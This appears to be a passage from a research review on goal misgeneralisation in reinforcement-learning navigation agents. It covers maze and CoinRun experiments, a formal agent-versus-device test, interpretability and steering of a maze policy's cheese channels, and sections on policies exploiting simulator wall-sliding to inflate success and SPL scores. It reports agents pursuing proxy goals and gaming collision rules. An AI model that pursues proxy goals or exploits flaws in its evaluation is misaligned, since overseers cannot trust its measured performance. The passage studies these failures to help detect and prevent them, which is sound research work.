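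Brown and Young also tested whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score s for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent chooses A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If one object's score is 1 higher than another's, the agent is predicted to choose it 73% of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. These agents had never trained with two objects in the same maze, so training had not forced their choices to be consistent. This is good evidence that a behavioural objective can summarise what an agent does in new situations.

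After 3 million steps of training on the second goal, features of the first goal still attracted the two-stage agents, even when the second goal didn't share them. Retraining a policy on a new goal may therefore leave some of its preference for the old goal in place.

### More keys than chests

In the corner mazes and CoinRun, the proxy coincided perfectly with the reward during training. To test a proxy that matched the reward less closely, Langosco and colleagues adapted a Procgen game called Heist into Keys and Chests, which Barnett had suggested in 2019. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for instance, the agent can open only three chests, so every key it picks up lets it open one more chest.

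The test reversed the ratio of keys to chests. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys were useless, and fetching them only delayed the reward. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of collected keys at the top right of the screen and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick them up while chests remained closed.

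Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The objective "collect all the keys, then open the chests" would describe many of the same routes.

### A formal test for goal-directed behaviour

People can easily describe behaviour in terms of goals, even when this adds nothing. For example, someone could describe a falling stone as trying to reach the ground, but Newton's laws predict its path better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to decide when a goal is a useful explanation. A "device" description maps a system's inputs directly to actions, while an "agent" description specifies the reward its actions maximise. Any system can be described in both ways, so the method calculates which description makes the recorded behaviour more probable.

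For a recorded route τ, the calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible rewards R, such as one for each square the system might be trying to reach, and give each a prior probability η(R). Then add up how probable the route would be under each: p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).
2. Do the same for all devices d on a list of possible devices: p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).
3. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

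Suppose that a robot makes 12 moves, each up, down, left or right, and that each is the only best move towards a certain square. To allow for mistakes, the model gives the robot a probability of 1 − ε of picking a best move and averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The probability of 12 correct moves is (1 − ε)¹², which averages 1/13. If there are 100 possible target squares, this square contributes 1/1,300 to p_agt. For simplicity, suppose that the other squares add almost nothing.

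The devices in this model react only to their last move and to what is directly in front of them. If a device meets the same situation n times and always makes the same move, the model gives this a probability of 6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)). When all 12 moves go along a straight corridor, the situation never changes, and the probability is 1/455. A device is then the better explanation, and the probability of an agent is 26%.

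Now suppose the route winds. The robot meets four different situations three times each, and in each it makes one move twice and another move once. The model gives the moves in each situation a probability of 1/60, and the moves in all four together a probability of about one in 13 million. An agent is now the better explanation by about 10,000 to 1, because a target square explains why the robot turned differently when the view ahead was the same.

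Orseau and colleagues applied their method to handmade routes. It attributed going in circles and turning at every wall to devices. It still attributed a route that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away to an agent, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to be efficient.

Langosco and colleagues built their definition of goal misgeneralisation on this method. A policy's goal has misgeneralised if, in the new environment, the policy gets a low reward and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average for its routes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal. They tested the definition on four kinds of routes on a 20 × 20 grid, which they generated with fixed rules instead of trained networks. The table shows negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better fit.

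| Case | How the route was made | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest route from a random start to the fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The goal moves, but the route leads to its old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 50 random moves, unless the route crosses the memorised path and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
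| Robust policy | Shortest route to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates capability failure from the other three cases. It gives the same result for the robust policy and the misgeneralised one because both pursue a goal, and only the reward distinguishes them. The agent and device scores were much closer for the capability failure than for the other cases. The negative logarithm of the probability of 50 random choices among four moves is 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost exactly the device score. The device explanation was no better than assuming random moves, and the agent explanation was worse.

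Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large or complex environments. They also acknowledge that the division into agents and devices doesn't suit some systems, such as groups of agents. They made the calculation only on the small grid, so their conclusions about the mouse and the CoinRun agent are based on where the agents went and on tests like the permeable wall.

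Their version of the method also assumes that each agent pursues a single square. The agent in Keys and Chests goes from key to key, so it could easily be misclassified as a device under a model with one target. Orseau and colleagues had already encountered this problem with a route that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. With a single fixed target, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and the device explanation scored 64.5, where lower is better. When they let the target change along the way, the agent explanation's score improved to 30.3, better than the device's.

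A more basic objection is that the answer depends on which goals and devices the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. A device that reacts to the whole maze image could follow routes that a device with a view of one square can't, so listing such devices would leave fewer routes that require a goal to explain them. Even so, a purely reactive system can be shorter to describe by a goal than by its mechanism. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

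### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues use a definition that doesn't need these lists and isn't limited to reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the system is still capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training would let it do the task well. If the mouse had to learn to reach cheese outside the corner almost from scratch, its trip to the corner would be a capability failure, although it might still count as goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

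The agent that follows its partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order came from earlier research on whether agents can learn by watching others, and was not designed to produce this failure. It trained in generated 3D worlds with obstacles. Its partner visited the spheres in the correct order but sometimes disappeared partway through, and the agent then had to continue from memory. The agent received no reward for following, but it was also trained to predict the partner's relative position, which may have made following easier to learn.

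In the test, the researchers paired the agent with three kinds of partner, each present throughout: one that knew the order, one that moved randomly, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. They ran each pairing in 100 worlds, each 32 m by 32 m with five spheres. The agent kept following the anti-expert despite the penalties. During training, no partner had led it to a wrong sphere, so it had little opportunity to learn to stop following when penalized.

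Only the partner's behaviour had changed, so the obstacles and the rules for placing the spheres did not cause this failure. A robot that learned to follow staff through a hospital could fail in the same way if it followed a lost visitor. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

All these experiments took place in simulation. No published work seems to show a physical robot navigating competently to the wrong goal because its goal misgeneralised, although roboticists may have reported such cases under other names. The wheeled robot that hit a dividing wall after training on open maps was an example of capability failure. To demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in a physical robot, a team would have to train it with the goal always in one place, move the goal, and record where the robot stops. Even in simulation, it isn't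 clear how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

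## What a maze-solving network represents inside

The mouse's route does not show what the network computes to choose its moves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied the activations of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving an image and choosing a move.

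The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. Its input is a picture of the whole maze. In training, the cheese was at a random spot in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. By the end of training, the mouse found it in nearly every episode.

### Cheese or corner?

To see whether the mouse was pursuing the cheese or the corner, the researchers ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 where the path to the cheese forked from the path to the corner and the cheese was outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had simply learned to go to the corner.

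They then used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of maze features into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. With three features it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese", which eliminated a little over a third of the errors. No prediction method could be perfect, because the mouse picks its moves partly at random.

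| Feature | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from fork to cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from fork to cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The first, from the cheese to the corner, matters most, although it doesn't directly affect how soon the mouse could collect the reward. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it refused a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. The mouse probably favored cheese near the corner because all the cheese it found in training was near the corner.

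The third feature, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, is doubtful. It has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, so the regression can't easily separate their effects. *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (Grietzer, 2023) describes additional evidence for the number of steps. When the researchers edited walls by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese, keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards it. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance from the fork didn't reduce the regression's accuracy. The later paper still concludes that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the mouse's pursuit of it, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

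Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression on 13 networks with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the first two features were negative in all 13. The third feature's coefficient was zero in three networks and positive in one. Networks trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never pursued cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, so "it learned the corner" describes those two much better than the main network in the study.

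### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Each channel is roughly a map of the image. In channel 55, the positive numbers are where the cheese is, and they move when the cheese moves. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 that track the cheese this way.

A channel that visibly tracks the cheese may still have no effect on the mouse's moves. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues copied the activations of the 11 channels from a run on one maze into a run on another, then let the network finish its computation. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if all the walls are different.

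Across 200 mazes, copying the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mainly by carrying the cheese's location, but they also seem to carry some other information.

A second comparison gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the 11 channels, the average change was 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when the location was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. The researchers had expected a clearer difference, but they note that averaging can hide large changes at a few important squares.

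### Redirecting the mouse

The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5 and changed nothing else in the network. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels worked slightly better.

To measure this, they calculated how probable each move on the direct route to a target was and took the geometric mean:

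P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

Here πᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i, and t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all targets when the researchers edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These aren't success rates. For a target ten steps away, a P of 0.695 gives the mouse only about a 2.6% chance of making ten correct moves in a row, although it could still arrive after a detour.

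Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also have other ways of tracking the cheese. Targets far from the path to the top right corner were harder to reach. In the discussion of the online version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, one of the researchers guessed that redirection would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right, but had not measured these rates.

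### Adding and subtracting vectors

Another method changes all 32,768 activations at once. The researchers recorded them at the mouse's starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. They subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese by definition. After the mouse moves, the result is no longer exactly the same as removing the cheese, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work.

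In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. It usually went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector wasn't just disrupting the network in general. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

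Grietzer suggested that the subtraction hides the cheese from the network at one location. This would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network could already detect the cheese. In several mazes the mouse did behave as if the cheese were absent, but in at least one it behaved differently.

The researchers made a similar vector for the top-right corner by editing a maze so that its path reached farther into that corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

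### Is a cheese channel a goal or a belief?

The paper describes the 11 channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. A reader suggested in the online discussion that channel 55 might instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, if someone falsified a robot's record of the goal's location on the six-room floor plan, the robot would drive to F but would still be looking for the same thing.

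One of the researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simpler operations like this one. Grietzer answered that different cheese channels seem to make the mouse more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. These replies are a reasonable defence of calling the channels part of a goal-seeking mechanism. But the results of the editing experiments are what one would expect if the channels only encode the cheese's location, and they don't show why the mouse sometimes fails to act on that information.

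*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to distinguish false beliefs from wrong goals in the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigates grid worlds. The researchers trained probes, small models that read information from a network's activations, to reconstruct the agent's map of its surroundings. They then checked whether its moves were optimal according to that map. If the agent takes the best route on a wrong map, the error comes from a false belief rather than a wrong goal.

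### Directions in the last layers

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) examines the same network closer to its output. It compares the network's activations in two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in the first and right in the second. In the last convolutional layer, the activations in channel 121 summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. High values in this channel meant roughly "go up", and high values in channel 73 meant "go right".

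When the cheese was in its training region and channel 73 had a high value at a fork, the cheese was to the right in 98% of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high value coincided with cheese to the right in only 33% of mazes, and in most of the others the path to the corner went right. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both cases. The last layers therefore seem to use the channel in the same way wherever the cheese is, even though the channel doesn't reliably indicate the way to the cheese outside the training region. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because forks were closer to the cheese when it was in the training region.

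Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects the route. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with the edit and 40% without it. The edit wouldn't be a general fix, because going up rarely helps in those mazes but is often necessary in others.

One hypothesis is that many components of the network each make movement in a particular direction more likely, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these effects. If so, the same "go up" channel can help move the agent to either destination.

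### One wrong goal or several?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The best evidence is that when the cheese vector is subtracted, the mouse mostly stops pursuing the cheese but still heads for the top right corner. Its behaviour is also more varied than a choice between the cheese and the corner, since it often stops short of the corner and in a few mazes goes to neither.

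But a single, unusual objective might explain much of the same behaviour. Grietzer proposes a mouse that values being near the corner at every step, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts later rewards, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse would be less willing to pursue cheese far from the corner or many steps away. Grietzer doubts that this model would predict the choices well but doesn't rule it out. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves through one maze, which choices at the fork alone can't show.

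Brown and Young found that fixed scores for goal objects predicted most of their agents' choices. Fixed scores for the cheese and the corner would not be enough to predict the mouse's choices, since its preference changes with the cheese's location. The two results needn't conflict, because Brown and Young's score for each object summarises choices over many different mazes.

In the discussion of Grietzer's post, one reader argued that the network might just be too weak, and predicted that an agent with a learned model of its environment would find the cheese more often. Another of the researchers replied that a version with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to find the cheese every time in training. This result shows that the network was large enough for its training task, but not that a different kind of agent would learn the same mixture of goals.

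The 5 × 5 network's behavior is therefore more complex than going to the corner. The mouse tends to head up and right through the maze, but turns aside for cheese that is close enough to the mouse or to the corner.

### The same mouse without walls

Even this description may hold only in mazes like those used in training. The generator leaves out loops, and it also makes every square with two even coordinates a corridor and every square with two odd coordinates a wall. This fixes 313 of the 625 squares in a 25 × 25 maze, and the network could depend on the pattern.

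*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested the network on a clear topology shift, a 15 × 15 maze with no inner walls. With no cheese present, the mouse preferred the upper right only near the edges and other corners. In the middle of the maze, its moves showed no clear direction. The pull towards the corner seems to depend partly on walls, but we can't tell from the results whether the mouse had lost a goal or the skill to pursue it. The post reports preferred moves at each square but doesn't report how often the mouse reached any location.

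Adding cheese changed the network's moves near the cheese but had little effect on moves farther away. Yet probes could detect the cheese almost perfectly in most layers, wherever the mouse was. At the layer with the 11 cheese channels, a probe could also predict the distance between mouse and cheese with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The network therefore has information about distant cheese that it hardly uses. These results are correlational and come from one network and one maze size.

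*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) examined how other networks represent the layout itself. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It found features that represent which places connect, and editing them changed the networks' solutions in predictable ways. Of these results, this is the closest to a topology shift, but the edits change the network's internal map instead of testing the network on a new kind of maze.

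*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) both study planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A network that plans its route could in principle adapt to a moved wall and still go to the wrong place.

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), a recurrent agent returned to the start each time it reached the goal but kept its internal memory. Its routes became shorter over repeated attempts in the same maze, which suggests that the memory held information about the layout. Moving a wall between attempts would show how quickly such an agent stops relying on its memory of the old layout.

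## Agents that exploit the simulator's collision rules

A navigation policy trained in a simulated building can come to depend on what happens when the agent hits a wall. Many simulators let the agent slide along the wall instead of stopping it. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy that uses this sliding to get around, which doesn't work for a physical robot.

### How wall sliding works

Habitat uses a navigation mesh, a precomputed map of the floor positions where the agent's cylindrical body fits, instead of simulating forces between the agent and the building. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark of collisions by agents that follow written directions, describes the two rules for a forward step that would end outside the mesh. If sliding is on, the simulator moves the agent's end position back onto the mesh; otherwise, it rejects the step and the agent stays where it was.

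Suppose an agent is touching a long wall and facing into it at 30 degrees, and the goal lies further along the wall. With sliding on, a forward step of 0.25 m moves the agent 0.25 × cos 30° = 0.22 m along the wall, and it receives about 0.21 under Habitat's distance reward. With sliding off, the same step earns −0.01 and the agent sees the same image again, so a policy without memory will probably repeat the action.

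The agent could instead make three turns of 10 degrees and drive parallel to the wall. The turns would take three steps, after which it would need 4 steps per metre, compared with 4.6 while sliding. Sliding is therefore quicker along any stretch of wall shorter than about 4.8 m. The reward is not faulty, but it slightly favours staying in contact with the wall when sliding is on.

Sliding can also make Habitat understate the length of the path. Habitat measures each step as the straight-line distance between the agent's start and end positions, even if the agent went around something. Suppose that in one step the agent slides 0.15 m to the corner of a cupboard and 0.20 m along the next side. It has travelled 0.35 m, but the straight line through the cupboard is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25 m.

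SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest one, and it uses the smaller number for the agent's path. If the shortest route is 5 m and the agent travels 5.4 m, its SPL should be 5/5.4, or 0.93. If it cuts four corners like the one above, the recorded path is 5.0 m and the SPL is 1. With six such corners, the recorded path is 4.8 m, which is shorter than any route a robot could drive. SPL can't rise above 1, so the last two corners don't improve the score, but they could offset a detour elsewhere.

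Sliding is common in video games because it gives human players smoother control. *ObjectNav Revisited* lists four other simulators that had it on by default in 2020, including AI2-THOR and DeepMind Lab.

### A robot and a copy of its room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found the exploit while checking whether scores in Habitat predict scores on a robot. They arranged cardboard boxes in three ways in a 6.5 by 10 m lab room and scanned each arrangement into the simulator. They then tested nine policies on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and on a simulated agent of the same size. Each policy drove five routes in each arrangement three times, in both the real room and the simulated copy, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours. They ended a run after 200 steps or 40 collisions.

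To compare the two sets of scores, they calculated what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

Here sᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, so the policies rank in the same order in simulation as on the robot. The simulated scores can still be inaccurate. If every policy scored exactly twice as high in simulation as on the robot, the SRCC would still be 1.

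With the 2019 Habitat Challenge settings, the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. All but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, but their success on the robot varied widely. The low correlation for success is therefore partly a ceiling effect, because the simulated success rates were too similar to rank the policies.

Kadian and colleagues then tested the same policies under 22 combinations of sliding (on or off) and actuation noise, which is random error in how far the agent moves or turns. The best combination, sliding off with no noise, raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. It also reduced the number of policy pairs that swapped places between simulation and reality from nine to five, out of 36.

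This is good evidence that the old settings made the simulator a poor guide to the robot. The improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine policies and room they reported on. They also suspected that their noise model didn't match the real robot, since the best setting was no noise.

### Do these policies "fail disastrously"?

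Of the nine policies tested on a robot in the lab room, three had trained with sliding on, and their SPL was 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64. Of the six trained with sliding off, the best scored 0.74 and the other five ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. At least in the lab room, these published scores don't support the claim by Kadian and colleagues that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", where a robot's bump sensors make it stop on contact. *ObjectNav Revisited* repeats the claim in the same words.

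Averaging the published SPL figures by type of training gives the following.

| Where the policies were tested | Trained with sliding (3 policies) | Trained without sliding (6 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Real lab room | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Copy of the lab room, sliding on | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Copy of the lab room, sliding off | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Other scanned buildings, sliding on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Other scanned buildings, sliding off | 0.34 | 0.46 |

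On the real robot, the policies trained with sliding did slightly better on average than the others. But the simulator overestimated their performance more. With sliding on, they scored 0.16 higher in the simulated copy of the room than in the real one, twice the difference for the other policies.

The last two rows best support the original warning. In the other buildings, which were furnished homes, offices and similar places, policies trained with sliding lost almost half their SPL when the researchers switched it off. A room with a few large boxes probably has fewer places to get stuck, and the robot could bump into things up to 40 times before an episode ended. A policy that did tolerably well in the lab might do much worse in a cluttered flat, but nobody tested these policies on a robot in one.

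The comparison also doesn't separate sliding from actuation noise. All three policies trained with sliding had no noise in training, and all six trained without sliding had some. The table therefore can't show how much of any difference is due to sliding. The noise may have harmed some policies, particularly those that used only a colour camera. Among those, the policy trained with sliding reached 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the two trained with noise.

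Kadian and colleagues also wrote a program that drives straight at the goal and follows any wall it meets, which gives a rough idea of how far wall contact alone can take an agent. The program had a full map, always went the shorter way round and never got stuck. It achieved an SPL of 0.46 in the scanned buildings, compared with 0.59 for one of the learned policies tested with sliding off. Following walls worked fairly well on short routes but hardly at all on those longer than 10 m, where the program's SPL was 0.05 and the policy's was 0.23.

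### What agents learn while sliding

Five years later, *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) found that sliding affects how agents learn to see. In the task it studied, the agent receives a photograph instead of coordinates and has to stop within 1 m of where the photograph was taken, so it must work out the direction of the goal by comparing the photograph with its current view.

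Earlier research had reported that FGPrompt, a small network that learned this task by reinforcement learning alone, succeeded in 92% of episodes. This nearly matched the 94% of DEBiT, a larger agent whose visual network had first learned to estimate the relative position of two camera views. Monaci and colleagues checked the published code of six systems, including DEBiT, and found that only FGPrompt had left sliding on.

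The researchers retrained both kinds of agent under identical conditions. When sliding was on in both training and testing, the small network succeeded in 83.6% of episodes and DEBiT in 90.5%. The next table shows the success rates when sliding was off in testing.

| Training | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Sliding on | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Sliding on, then more training with sliding off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

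The first row shows that most of the small network's apparent success depended on sliding. (The paper's summary of this result labels the realistic setting "Sliding=True", but its tables show that the label should be "Sliding=False".) More surprisingly, the second row shows that the small network did better in tests without sliding if it had trained *with* sliding. A further 100 million steps of training without sliding raised its success to 65.7%, about twice the rate of the agent that had trained without sliding from the start.

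Monaci and colleagues propose that an agent trained without sliding keeps getting stuck and seldom reaches the last few metres of a route, so it rarely sees the place in the photograph and gets little practice at recognising it. With sliding on, the agent slides along the walls it hits and reaches the goal more often, so its visual network gets more useful training.

To check this, they transferred parts of the network separately. When they kept only the visual part of the agent trained with sliding and retrained the rest without sliding, success was 38.5% if the visual part kept learning and 26.4% if they froze it. Keeping only the part that chooses actions gave at most 6.1%. They also trained probes to estimate the goal's relative position from each agent's visual features. The estimates were within 2 m and 20 degrees in 41.6% of cases for the agent trained with sliding and 31.9% for the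 agent trained without it.

DEBiT is a useful comparison because its visual network was already good and stayed frozen during navigation training. Training with sliding could not improve that network and only hurt performance. Success was 59.5% with sliding and 81.7% without it, and more training without sliding recovered most of the loss. This fits the explanation well. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the tables give one figure per setting and don't show how much results vary between training runs, but differences of 20 points or more in opposite directions would be hard to attribute to chance.

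The agents also failed in different ways. The small network trained without sliding usually stopped too early, in the wrong place. The one trained with sliding mostly got stuck far from the goal and ran out of time. We would expect this second pattern when a simulator exploit stops working, and it looks like a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralisation.

These results suggest that engineers could train with sliding at first and switch it off later. That helped the small network a great deal, but it still did much worse than DEBiT, so pre-training the visual network seems to be a better use of effort. None of these tests involved a physical robot.

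### More detailed physics is not always better

In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested whether a more realistic simulator would fix the problems caused by false collision rules. They used simulated four-legged robots and a real one, Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained some policies in a "dynamic" simulation, which calculates the forces on the robot's body and legs 240 times a second, and others in a "kinematic" simulation, which moves the robot to where its commanded speed would take it. The kinematic simulator keeps the robot in place if the new position would cause a collision, so these policies had no opportunity to learn to slide.

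On the real Spot, each type of policy drove 15 episodes in an office lobby that was not in the training data.

| Training | Success on Spot | Average commands per episode | Average near-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, in Habitat | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Dynamic, in Habitat | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Dynamic, in iGibson | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |

The last column counts how often Spot came within 0.20 m of an obstacle. The manufacturer's own safety system prevented actual collisions.

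Truong and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, policies overfit to the details of the simulated physics. For one of the robots, a policy trained with Habitat's dynamic simulation succeeded 49.8% of the time there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. Second, kinematic simulation is much faster, so the kinematic policies trained on about 500 million steps, compared with 50 million for the dynamic ones. Even with more than twice as much training time, the dynamic policies remained 12 percentage points behind in a test with dynamic physics.

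These two explanations are hard to separate because the researchers didn't compare policies trained for equal numbers of steps. The dynamic policies may have failed mainly because they had too little training, much like the small network that kept getting stuck. The study also relied on Spot's built-in controller to turn speed commands into leg movements. The researchers acknowledge that their approach wouldn't suit tasks such as learning to walk, where contact forces are central.

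Bono, Poirier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to navigate efficiently and precisely in real environments*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They wanted a wheeled robot to keep moving while it computed its next command, so the policy had to anticipate how far the robot would roll. They recorded how the real robot responded to commands and added a simple model of its acceleration and braking to Habitat. The policy trained with this model succeeded in 8 of 20 episodes in an office (40%), while a policy trained with Habitat's usual fixed steps and turns succeeded in 3 of 20 (15%). With so few episodes, the size of the improvement is uncertain. In 2,500 simulated episodes with realistic motion, the first policy succeeded 97.4% of the time and the second 58.2%.

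The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both support using a simple model fitted to the actual robot over a detailed one that may be wrong in many small ways. Bono and colleagues used a model with only eight parameters that leaves out friction and contact forces. Truong and colleagues also found that Spot took more efficient routes when they added actuation noise measured on the real robot to their kinematic simulation.

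Bono and colleagues also noticed that when the robot didn't line up properly with a doorway and got stuck, early versions of the policy tended to give up on the doorway and look for another route. They suspect that the robot seldom got stuck this way in simulation, so the policy learned to give up on a blocked passage too quickly. As a stopgap, they erased the policy's memory every 10 seconds. On the floor plan with six rooms, a robot that gave up on the doorway between A and D would have no other way to B.

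### What benchmarks do about collisions

Switching sliding off changes what happens after a collision, but the score still includes no penalty for collisions. A rejected step adds nothing to the path length, so a robot that hits a wall 30 times and then takes the shortest route still gets an SPL of 1. Bono and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their policy with a conventional planner that used a map. The planner succeeded in 80% of episodes and the policy, after extra training on a scan of the building, in 55%. But the planner had many more collisions, which none of their measures included.

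Benchmarks for agents that follow written or spoken directions still differ on whether an agent may slide along an obstacle after hitting it. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) notes that R2R-CE, a standard benchmark, allows sliding, while the related RxR-CE forbids it. Both models tested on RxR-CE in the paper did significantly better with sliding allowed.

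Researchers have often dealt with the stricter rule by adding an escape routine. *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)* reports that most existing agents were unaware of collisions. Its controller for RxR-CE compares the current image with the previous one and, if they are nearly the same, tries a forward step in several preset directions until one works. This is a sensible way to finish more episodes, but the agent still has to hit something before the routine starts, and on a real robot each attempt could cause another collision.

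Without a routine for getting free, getting stuck can end an agent's attempt. The simulator in *AdaVLN* (2024), which adds people walking through the rooms, doesn't let robots slide. Getting free after hitting a wall was nearly impossible for the paper's test agent, which used a GPT model to choose its moves.

Newer benchmarks measure contact directly. *Successful but Unsafe* runs six existing agents, without retraining, on 1,839 episodes of R2R-CE and 1,223 of RxR-CE under Habitat's sliding and blocking rules. It counts a contact whenever the navigation mesh shortens a forward step. *RVN-Bench* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same test and ends the episode at the first collision. Both tests can miss contacts. An agent that cuts the corner of a cupboard, as in the earlier example, still ends up the full 0.25 m from where it started, so the step may not appear to have been shortened.

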